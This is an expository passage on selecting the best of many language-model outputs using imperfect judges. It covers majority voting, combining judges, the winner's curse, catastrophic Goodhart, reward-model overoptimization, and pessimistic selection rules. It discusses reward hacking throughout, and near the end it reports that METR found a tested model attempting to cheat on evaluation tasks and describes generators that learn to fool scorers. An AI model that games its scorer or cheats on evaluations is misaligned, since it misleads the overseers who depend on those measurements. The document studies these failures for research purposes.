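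Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found a way around that last weakness. If two solutions disagree, at least one contains an error, and the point where they differ is a good place to look for it. Their system drew 200 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and asked the same model repeatedly whether each was correct. It averaged each candidate's verdicts and settled near-ties by comparing the leading candidates in pairs.

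| Problem set | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Best of 200 by self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 contest problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few problems means little, but on LiveBench Reasoning the judge's choices solved 97 problems, compared with 75 for the most common answer. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 candidates gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The judge gave that candidate an average score of 98%, compared with 76% for the next-best answer and 36% for the most common one.

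Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the questions for which at least one candidate was right. Accuracy on these questions rose as n grew, even though more candidates give the judge more chances to go wrong. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to include a right answer with a clean, well-argued solution, which is easier to recognise than a right answer with gaps in its reasoning. The top scores in this experiment went mostly to right answers. The experiment stopped at 200 candidates, and the questions had definite answers.

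Elsewhere the results are mixed. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied models that plan workflows and replaced a majority vote with GPT-4o as judge. The effect ranged from 6 more tasks solved to 22 fewer, although GPT-4o saw only some of the candidates. In 181 cases where the vote was wrong but a right plan was among the top three, a more targeted judge picked the right plan 90 times, compared with 66 expected from guessing. When this judge could overrule the vote everywhere, it overturned correct decisions more often than it fixed wrong ones.

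*Selecting or Solving?* points out that a strong model can do well as a judge by answering the question itself and then picking the candidate that matches. If it does this, most of the candidates are unnecessary, and asking the strong model directly would take less compute. Its success may also not carry over to harder problems, where the judge can't find the answer alone and has to recognise it.

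### Majority voting

The simplest method has no judge in the usual sense and returns the most common final answer among the candidates. This works for numbers and multiple-choice questions, but not for the tenant's letters, since no two would be identical. The method needs no training, and persuasive writing can't affect the result because only the final answers count.

Voting fails when the generator's most common answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick prove that as n grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is right. On the other problems, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win, even though the pool is also more likely to contain a right one. A right answer can win without an absolute majority. With 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, the vote was right on 45% of the MATH-500 problems. On more than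 half of those, fewer than half the samples were right, but the right answer won because the errors were scattered over many different answers. The vote had mostly settled by about 64 samples.

Voting can also discard a correct first answer. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) counts how often a vote among five samples overturned a correct answer that the model had given by taking the most probable word at each step. For large models, this was rare compared with the errors that voting fixed. In the worst case among small models, a compressed version of Qwen-0.5B on MATH-500, a perfect rule for when to skip the vote would have added 7 points of accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) estimates that choosing the best n for each hard science problem would raise the accuracy of two small models by about 10 to 14 points over a single sample. The rules it tested for choosing n without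 knowing the correct answers recovered little or none of that gain.

### Right answers that nobody picked

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between coverage and the success of the chosen answer the generation-verification gap. It varies enormously:

| Generator and problems | Judge | Right answer present | Right answer chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | Majority vote | 88% | 45% | Bay and Yearick |
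| Llama-3-8B, MATH | Majority vote | 98% | about 43% | Iyengar |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K school mathematics | Majority vote | 100% | 87% | Bay and Yearick |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT contest problems | Pairwise model judge | 43% | about 42% | *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* |

The last row comes from *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which has a model compare candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, judging each quality separately. No candidate was correct for 57% of the contest problems, and the judge chose a wrong candidate over a correct one on only 1.1%. Some of those errors happened because a correct candidate met another strong one in an early round.

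Bay and Yearick conclude from the older models that the bottleneck is recognising right answers. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that the bottleneck depends on the generator and the judge, and that a better generator would now help more on such problems than a better judge. The rows differ in model, problems and judge, so they can't show which of these caused the different results.

Coverage can also exaggerate the gap. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The vote scored 22.4 points below coverage for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8 below for Qwen3-4B. As with Pythia-160M on MATH, lucky guesses probably account for some of that gap, because 32 random guesses among four options would almost always include the right one.

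### Combining judges

Combining several judges might correct for the errors of any one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected 33 reward models and language-model judges whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Inaccurate judges make a plain average less accurate. Weighting the judges by their accuracy improved on the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but calculating those weights required the correct answers to the test questions.

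Their system, Weaver, estimates the accuracies with almost no labelled answers. It turns each score into a vote, $S_i$, for or against a candidate. If $Y$ is whether the candidate is actually right, and the judges err independently once $Y$ is fixed, then

$$\Pr(S_i,S_j)=\sum_{y}\Pr(S_i\mid Y=y)\,\Pr(S_j\mid Y=y)\,\Pr(Y=y).$$

The left side is how often two judges vote in a given way, which can be counted directly. The overall share of right answers comes from a labelled sample of 1% of the data. With enough pairs of judges, the equations determine each judge's accuracy. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics datasets, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025.

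The independence assumption is doubtful. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges from the Weaver data on wrong answers to MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 51% of them. If the judges erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would be accepted by six or more judges, but a third were. Selecting answers by the combined Weaver score still worked well on MATH-500, where 86% to 93% of the selected answers were right, against about 81% with the language-model judges alone. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, only about 43% were right, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

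Whether repeated judging helps also depends on shared errors, because a majority vote reinforces whichever verdict is already more common for an answer. Replacing one verdict with a majority of nine raises the ceiling only if it increases acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that acceptance rose by a factor of 1.03 for right answers and 1.05 for wrong ones, and the extra verdicts made almost no difference to success. On GPQA, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and using nine verdicts added 4.8 points at n = 64.

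Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the survey-sampling formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, nine such judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Amazon's Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that agreement among nearly identical judges doesn't count as a consensus.

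Another remedy is to combine judges of different kinds. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, first remove every candidate that fails a hard check. A program must parse, load and run on an example, and an answer based on documents must cite documents that exist. Tools and model judges then give the remaining candidates graded scores, $p_v$, for qualities such as code style or relevance. The system combines these scores as $\sum_v w_v\log p_v$, so a near-zero score on any one quality sharply lowers the total. A language model reads each task beforehand and sets the weights $w_v$.

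The experiments covered code security, robot plans, competitive programming and questions about documents, usually with eight candidates. The gain over taking the first candidate was largest where that candidate was often bad. On document questions, gpt-oss-20B's joint score for being correct and making no unsupported claims rose from 0.58 to 0.79, while Phi-4's fell from 0.735 to 0.713. The test sets were small, from 15 to 150 tasks, so differences of one or two hundredths are mostly noise.

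The carefully chosen weights did not measurably outperform equal weights on any of the four kinds of task, because the candidates that survived the hard checks had such similar soft scores that reweighting rarely changed the winner. On the 150 programming problems, the largest set, the full system raised the share of hidden tests that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed from 0.481 to 0.656. Ignoring the soft scores and choosing the program that passed the most visible tests raised it to 0.676. Adding weaker scores can make the choice worse when one check already tracks true quality closely.

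## Why more samples can make the chosen output worse

Giving an imperfect judge more candidates never lowers the winning proxy score, because the highest of 100 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first ten. The effect on true quality depends on the judge's errors. Random error across all candidates makes the winner look better than it is, but quality still rises with n. If the judge greatly overrates a few rare outputs, quality can rise at first and then fall as n grows.

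### Noise and the winner's curse

Suppose the true quality of the tenant's drafts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and her judgment adds an independent error with the same distribution. Her score for a draft is the sum of the two, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of a high score on average, and the winning draft's true quality averages only 1.77.

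More generally, if quality $V$ and error $X$ are independent normal variables with mean zero, the expected quality of a draft with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X=u]=u\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
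| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 100 drafts, this tenant does about as well as a perfect judge would do with 16.

Economists call the gap between the first two results the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated the value most, so it overpays. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) extend the idea to anyone who ranks options by estimated value, and show that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. The shortfall is smaller when the true values are further apart, and this still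 held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

The curse makes the tenant too optimistic about the draft she sends, but she is still right to send it. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so more drafts help. If true quality falls as the proxy score rises, the judge must be making a different kind of error.

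### Rare outputs that fool the judge

Now suppose the tenant ranks ordinary letters perfectly, but one draft in 1,000 cites an invented statute so convincingly that she always ranks it first and sends it. The probability that she sends such a letter from a pool of n drafts is $1-0.999^n$, which is 1% at n = 10, 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

In this example, ordinary drafts again average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5. A draft that cites the invented statute is worth 20, because the landlord's lawyer looks up the statute and finds that it doesn't exist.

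| n | Chance of sending an invented statute | Average true quality | Win rate against one fresh draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 60.0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 67.2 | 90.0% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 68.8 | 93.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 67.5 | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 40.7 | 36.8% |

Average quality peaks at about 40 drafts. With 1,000, she would do much better to send the first draft unread.

An ordinary test of her judgment would probably miss the problem. If she were tested on ranking 100 random drafts, there would be a 90% chance that none contained the invented statute, and she would get a perfect mark. The flaw's rarity also protects her when n is small, because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. At n = 10, a flaw that affects one output in 1,000 can affect at most one choice in 100, but this protection disappears as n grows.

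### When large errors are too common

Real judges make errors of many sizes. As n grows, the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, compared with differences in quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Insurance losses are often heavy-tailed, so one hurricane can cost more than thousands of ordinary claims combined. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

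Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy score that is the sum of true quality $V$ and an independent error $X$. They ask how good an output is on average if its score exceeds a threshold $t$. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as raising n, since the best of n is roughly an output from the top $1/n$ of scores. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, they prove under mild further conditions that

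$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

Suppose the judge's error is independent of quality. If the error's tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and quality's tail shrinks at least exponentially, the outputs with the most extreme scores are no better on average than a single random one. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

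The difference comes from how an output is most likely to reach a very high score. Suppose the score is quality plus error, and quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from an even split, with 5 from quality and 5 from error, as from average quality and an error of 10. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with a probability density that falls as $1/x^4$, average quality with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split, so an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error.

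Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. In their result, quality falls back to its starting level but no lower, because when errors are independent of quality, an enormous overestimate carries no information about how good the output is. The tenant's letters fall below the starting level because the drafts she overrates are also bad. This can happen even without a heavy tail. Scores limited to between 0 and 100 cannot have one, but a judge using that scale could still give 100 to every letter that cites an invented statute.

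Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor warning sign. If a generator shifts a small probability, $c/t$, onto outputs that score above $t$, its average score rises by about $c$. As $t$ grows, the shift becomes so small that the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a generator can reach any average score this way with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base distribution.

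To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for high-scoring word sequences. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the generator's average, and the generator was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The evidence suggests light tails, at least for Starling and the one smaller reward model they also tested. However, it concerns scores rather than errors, and nobody can measure errors without knowing true quality. The reassuring half of the researchers' theory also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not the case in practice.

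### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first careful measurement of the decline. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. The proxies then chose among outputs from a generator in the GPT-3 family.

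As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the change in gold score for best-of-n followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

By this formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline can take a very large number of samples. If the peak came at n = 100, or 3.62 nats, the gold score would return to its starting level at about 14.5 nats, which requires about five million samples. Quality in the tenant's example collapsed much sooner because all her errors were severe and came from a single flaw.

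Gao and colleagues connect lower values of $\alpha$ with noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute most of $\beta$ to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, and more training comparisons generally raised the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance.

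The generator with 6 billion parameters started with better outputs than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. The gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The experiment also included reinforcement learning, which trains the generator step by step to produce outputs that score well. The best fit for this method was $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Reinforcement learning moved the outputs much further from the base distribution to achieve the same improvement, and its gold score declined at a larger divergence. Best-of-n stays closer because it only chooses among outputs the original generator wrote. Equal divergences therefore don't mean that two methods have optimized equally against the judge. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher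 peak.

The setup probably leaves out some errors that matter in practice. The gold and proxy models belonged to the same family, so they may have shared errors that human judges would not make. The gold score could also differ from what people want, which the experiment couldn't detect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. It also cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model.

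### Where the peak lies

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the turning point formally in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They consider methods in which increasing a setting, such as n, raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if average true quality falls beyond some value of the setting, which they call the hacking threshold, while the other two keep rising. For the average quality of the tenant's letters, the threshold is about 40 drafts.

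As in the earlier calculation of the KL divergence, give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, this time by proxy score. If $r_t(u)$ is the true quality of outputs at rank $u$, the threshold satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive only for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$, so a slightly larger n moves probability from the ranks below that point to those above it. At the threshold n, the quality gained from the higher ranks equals the quality lost from the lower ones. For n = 100, the dividing rank is about 0.99. Whether to go beyond 100 samples therefore depends on how the top 1% of outputs by proxy score compare in quality with those ranked just below them. Testing the judge on typical outputs provides little information about this comparison.

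Khalaf and colleagues conclude that quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the 30% of outputs that the judge scores lowest are good, the next 60% are bad, the next 9% are good and the top 1% are bad. The chosen output is then good 39% of the time at n = 1, 26% at n = 2, 71% at n = 25 and less than 1% at n = 500, so quality changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score increases. Without some such condition, quality may recover after a first decline or collapse after an improvement.

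In their experiments, the judges were small reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. They chose among as many as 12,600 responses to each of 800 requests. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as the number of responses grew, while in others the judge disagreed with the larger model so consistently that any selection made the outputs worse. All the judges had the same basic design, so knowing how a judge was built would not have told a user whether a threshold existed or where it was.

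### How much a judge's errors can cost

Huang and colleagues ask how much quality selection can lose in the worst case. They measure the judge's error as the average squared difference between its score and true quality over outputs from the base distribution:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\right].$$

They then compare the chosen output with the output of a better generator, $\pi^*$. The regret is the difference in expected true quality. How difficult it is to match $\pi^*$ depends on the coverage coefficient,

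$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A high coefficient means that the base distribution covers $\pi^*$ poorly. For example, if $\pi^*$ produces only letters from the best 1% of the base distribution, in the same relative proportions, each of those letters is 100 times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the base distribution, so $C=100$.

For any selection rule that uses only the candidates' scores and probabilities, there is a case in which the regret is at least

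$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the judge has $\varepsilon=0.02$, a small error overall. If all of that error falls on the best 1% of letters, the typical error there is 0.2, ten times as large. The bound implies an unavoidable loss of at least 0.05 in the worst case, however many drafts the tenant requests.

Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with scores between 0 and 1, its regret is at most about

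$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an output as good as those of $\pi^*$. The second term rises because best-of-n can make the outputs with the largest errors up to n times as likely, so the average squared error among the chosen outputs can be up to $n\varepsilon^2$. The two terms balance when n is about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then on the order of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. For $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, n would be about 290 and each term about 0.34. The best possible rule would have regret on the order of 0.2. These figures ignore constants, so they show how the quantities scale but not how large the loss would be in a real application.

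The paper also constructs cases in which regret does grow with n in this way, and others in which no choice of n lets best-of-n match the best possible rule. When outputs are simply right or wrong, an ideal generator only has to make all right answers more likely by the same factor, and best-of-n is nearly optimal with a well-chosen n. But the right n depends on the request and on errors that the scores don't reveal.

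Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers, so they could measure true quality. They generated 20,000 answers to each question and used OASST, a small reward model, as the judge. For several generators, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, although the proxy score kept rising. They also tried stronger judges. The table below shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini at n = 8,192.

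| Judge | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

Choosing from thousands of samples doesn't always give a worse result than generating a single answer. With the three stronger judges, Phi-3-Mini was much more accurate than it was with a single answer on both sets of problems. The table can't show whether accuracy had peaked at a smaller n.

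### Average quality or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that average quality is often the wrong measure. For a conversation or a story, people can usually say which of two outputs they prefer, but nobody can measure the true quality of either. Squared error has a related flaw, because multiplying all of a judge's scores by ten would change its squared error but not its choices.

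They judge the chosen output by its win rate against the base distribution instead. Their measure of the judge's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is how often the judge ranks a random pair of base outputs differently from true quality, with half weight when only one of the two rankings has a tie. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of that of a better generator by at most

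$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal E_n(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the total amount by which the better generator's probabilities exceed n times the base distribution's. If the better generator writes only the best 1% of letters, each 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, this term is one half at n = 50 and zero from n = 100. Sriraman and Block prove that, with the right n, best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible selection rule in the worst case.

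The conclusion that best-of-n is inherently inferior for open-ended tasks doesn't hold if the aim is to win comparisons. Huang and colleagues' proof relied on rare outputs with large differences in quality. These affect an average much more than a win rate, because an output can win each comparison only once, however good it is.

A large n is still risky because the first term grows with n. If a judge misorders one pair in ten, $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches 1 at n = 10, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Best-of-n may still work well with such a judge.

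The choice of measure can change the best n considerably. In the letter example, the win rate peaks at about 31 drafts, close to the peak in average quality at 40. Now suppose that sending the invented statute leads to a costly countersuit, so that such a letter is worth −500 points instead of 20. The win rate hardly changes and still peaks at about 31 drafts, because a letter worth 20 already lost to almost every ordinary draft. But average quality now peaks at five drafts. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee good average quality. Their result therefore suits tasks where what matters is which output people prefer, while the earlier analysis remains relevant where a rare mistake can be very harmful.

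Both analyses propose selection rules meant to keep performance from collapsing as n grows. Both assume the generator's base distribution is fixed, so neither covers a generator that becomes better at producing outputs that fool the judge.

### Generators that find the scorer's faults

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a more capable generator. Their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, so they produced bad outputs with high scores only by chance or through gradual training. A generator that can work out how the judge works may produce such outputs much more often.

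In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On some tasks the model tried to cheat, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
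|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours was far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. R&D World reported that the rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had found in any public model.

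METR was measuring ability, but cheating would be a bigger problem for a system that used the same scorer to choose the best of n attempts. If a generator's rate of successful cheating rises from one attempt in 1,000 to one in ten, the chance that a pool of ten contains at least one such attempt rises from 1% to 65%.

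## Selection rules that allow for errors in the judge

Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest score, so one large overestimate by the judge can determine which candidate is chosen. The simplest precaution is to keep n small enough that such overestimates are rare among the candidates. Other rules allow a large n but give the top score less weight, or change what the judge compares. Most of these rules have their own setting, and its best value depends on judge errors that can't be seen in the scores.

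### Choosing n

The direct way to choose n is to try several values on tasks where success can be measured. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) does this for robot control. At each step a learned judge chooses the robot's next action from n candidates. The researchers tried n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on four tasks. Average success was highest at 32, but only slightly higher than at 8 or 16. A step took 1.5 times as long with 8 candidates as with one, and 3.5 times as long with 32. The researchers chose 32, though 8 would be reasonable for a robot that has to react quickly.

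Khalaf and colleagues look for the turning point with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true quality, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and numerically solves their equation for the hacking threshold. Someone has to measure true quality for the sample, perhaps with a better reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The method also assumes that quality changes direction only once as n grows. If it can change direction twice, the solution may be a low point or the smaller of two peaks. The sample must also be large, because a threshold near n = 100 depends heavily on the top 1% of outputs, and a sample of 100 contains about one of those.

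Many companies have a different kind of data, with one answer per request and a record of how it turned out, such as whether the customer accepted it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to estimate how well best-of-n would have done. It weights each outcome by the answer's rank $u$, the fraction of answers to the same request that score lower. An answer at rank $u$ would win $nu^{n-1}$ times as often under best-of-n as it appears in single draws, so its outcome gets that weight. At n = 100, the weight is about 37 at rank 0.99 and close to zero at rank 0.9. The method estimates the rank by drawing more answers to the same request and scoring them. It doesn't need the generator's probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold.

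When a few answers count so heavily, the estimate is noisy. The researchers therefore start with a model that predicts outcomes and use the records to correct it. For $m$ recorded requests, the estimate is

$$\hat V_n=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left[\hat v_{n,i}+w_{n,i}\,(z_i-\hat z_i)\right],$$

where $\hat v_{n,i}$ is the predicted outcome of the answer best-of-n would choose, $w_{n,i}$ is the weight of the recorded answer, $z_i$ is its actual outcome and $\hat z_i$ its predicted one. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with a poor predictor, the predictions alone were wrong by 0.37 for best-of-256, while the corrected estimate was off by only 0.003 on average. Any single estimate was still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval 0.46 wide at n = 256, compared with 0.05 at n = 8.

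Schweisthal and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound for each n, which is the estimated improvement over a single draw minus a margin for uncertainty wide enough to cover all values of n at once. Their rule picks the n with the largest lower bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. They use the bound because choosing the n with the highest estimate would lead to the winner's curse again. With enough records, the chance that the chosen n does worse than single draws is at most about the error rate the user sets, such as 5%.

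The researchers tested the rule on GSM8K with 512 stored answers per problem. When OASST judged Qwen3.5-4B's answers, a fixed n of 256 often lowered accuracy. The rule led to fewer harmful choices of n than picking the n with the highest estimate. But it still sets one n for all requests, so it protects average quality but not the quality of each answer.

### Giving the top score less weight

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and then chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It picks candidate $i$, whose score is $\hat r_i$, with probability

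$$\frac{e^{\lambda \hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda \hat r_j}}.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, every candidate becomes equally likely to be chosen, as if the judge had not read the drafts. The rule becomes ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

The table shows how this rule and two others, explained below, would spread their choices across five drafts. The settings are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show which rule is best.

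| Draft's score | Best-of-5 | Soft best-of-5, λ = 5 | Pessimism, β = 0.2 | Random from the top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 69% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9% | 15% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Softening limits how much selection can raise any output's probability. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each term in the denominator is at least 1, so no candidate's chance of being picked exceeds $e^\lambda/n$. An output with base probability $p$ appears $np$ times on average in the pool, so its chance of being returned is at most $e^\lambda p$. This limit doesn't depend on $n$, so with $\lambda=2$, no output becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as it was before selection, even with a million candidates.

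Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a fixed n, the best $\lambda$ is the value at which score and true quality are no longer correlated among the outputs the rule returns. In one experiment, they used 60,000 responses to one request and made the judge rank the top 5% in the wrong order. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n, but finding that $\lambda$ required knowing true quality. With judges that were misleading at every n, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which means ignoring the judge.

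The rule has two settings, n and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative with only one, Best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-n but draws n at random, as one plus a Poisson-distributed number. If scores are expressed as ranks, the resulting distribution's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for its average proxy score. This makes selection more efficient, but the user still has to find the point where quality starts to fall.

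### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues use weights that rise in a straight line instead of exponentially. Their rule aims to produce each output with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\left(0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where the user sets $\beta$ and the algorithm finds the cutoff $\tau$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below the cutoff are never chosen on purpose. A small $\beta$ concentrates the choice on the highest scores, and a large one keeps it closer to the base distribution. The procedure has five steps:

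1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the $\tau$ at which the candidates' weights average 1. For the five drafts in the table, $\tau$ is 0.35.
3. Calculate the largest weight possible, which belongs to an output with the maximum score.
4. Draw up to n new candidates one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by that largest weight, and return the first one accepted.
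5. If none is accepted, return one more draw without judging it.

This is rejection sampling in the statistical sense. The researchers call the approach pessimism because it treats a very high score on a rare output as a likely overestimate. With scores between 0 and 1, the cutoff is never below $-\beta$, so no output can become more than $1+1/\beta$ times as likely as in the base distribution, or 11 times for $\beta=0.1$. Extra candidates only help the algorithm estimate the cutoff and find a candidate to accept. They don't make the selection stronger, so a large n is safe. With exponential weights, the limit would be about $e^{1/\beta}$, or 22,000 times for the same $\beta$, and rejection sampling could need a similar number of candidates.

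Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $\beta$ and a large enough n, the regret is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, this matches the best any selection rule can guarantee, apart from constants. In the earlier example with $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta$ would be 0.002 and the regret on the order of 0.2, compared with 0.34 for best-of-n. The rule needs a larger pool, about 500 candidates instead of 290. Quality can still decline from an early peak, but not below the guaranteed minimum. The ideal $\beta$ depends on the judge's error and the generator's coverage, which users usually don't know.

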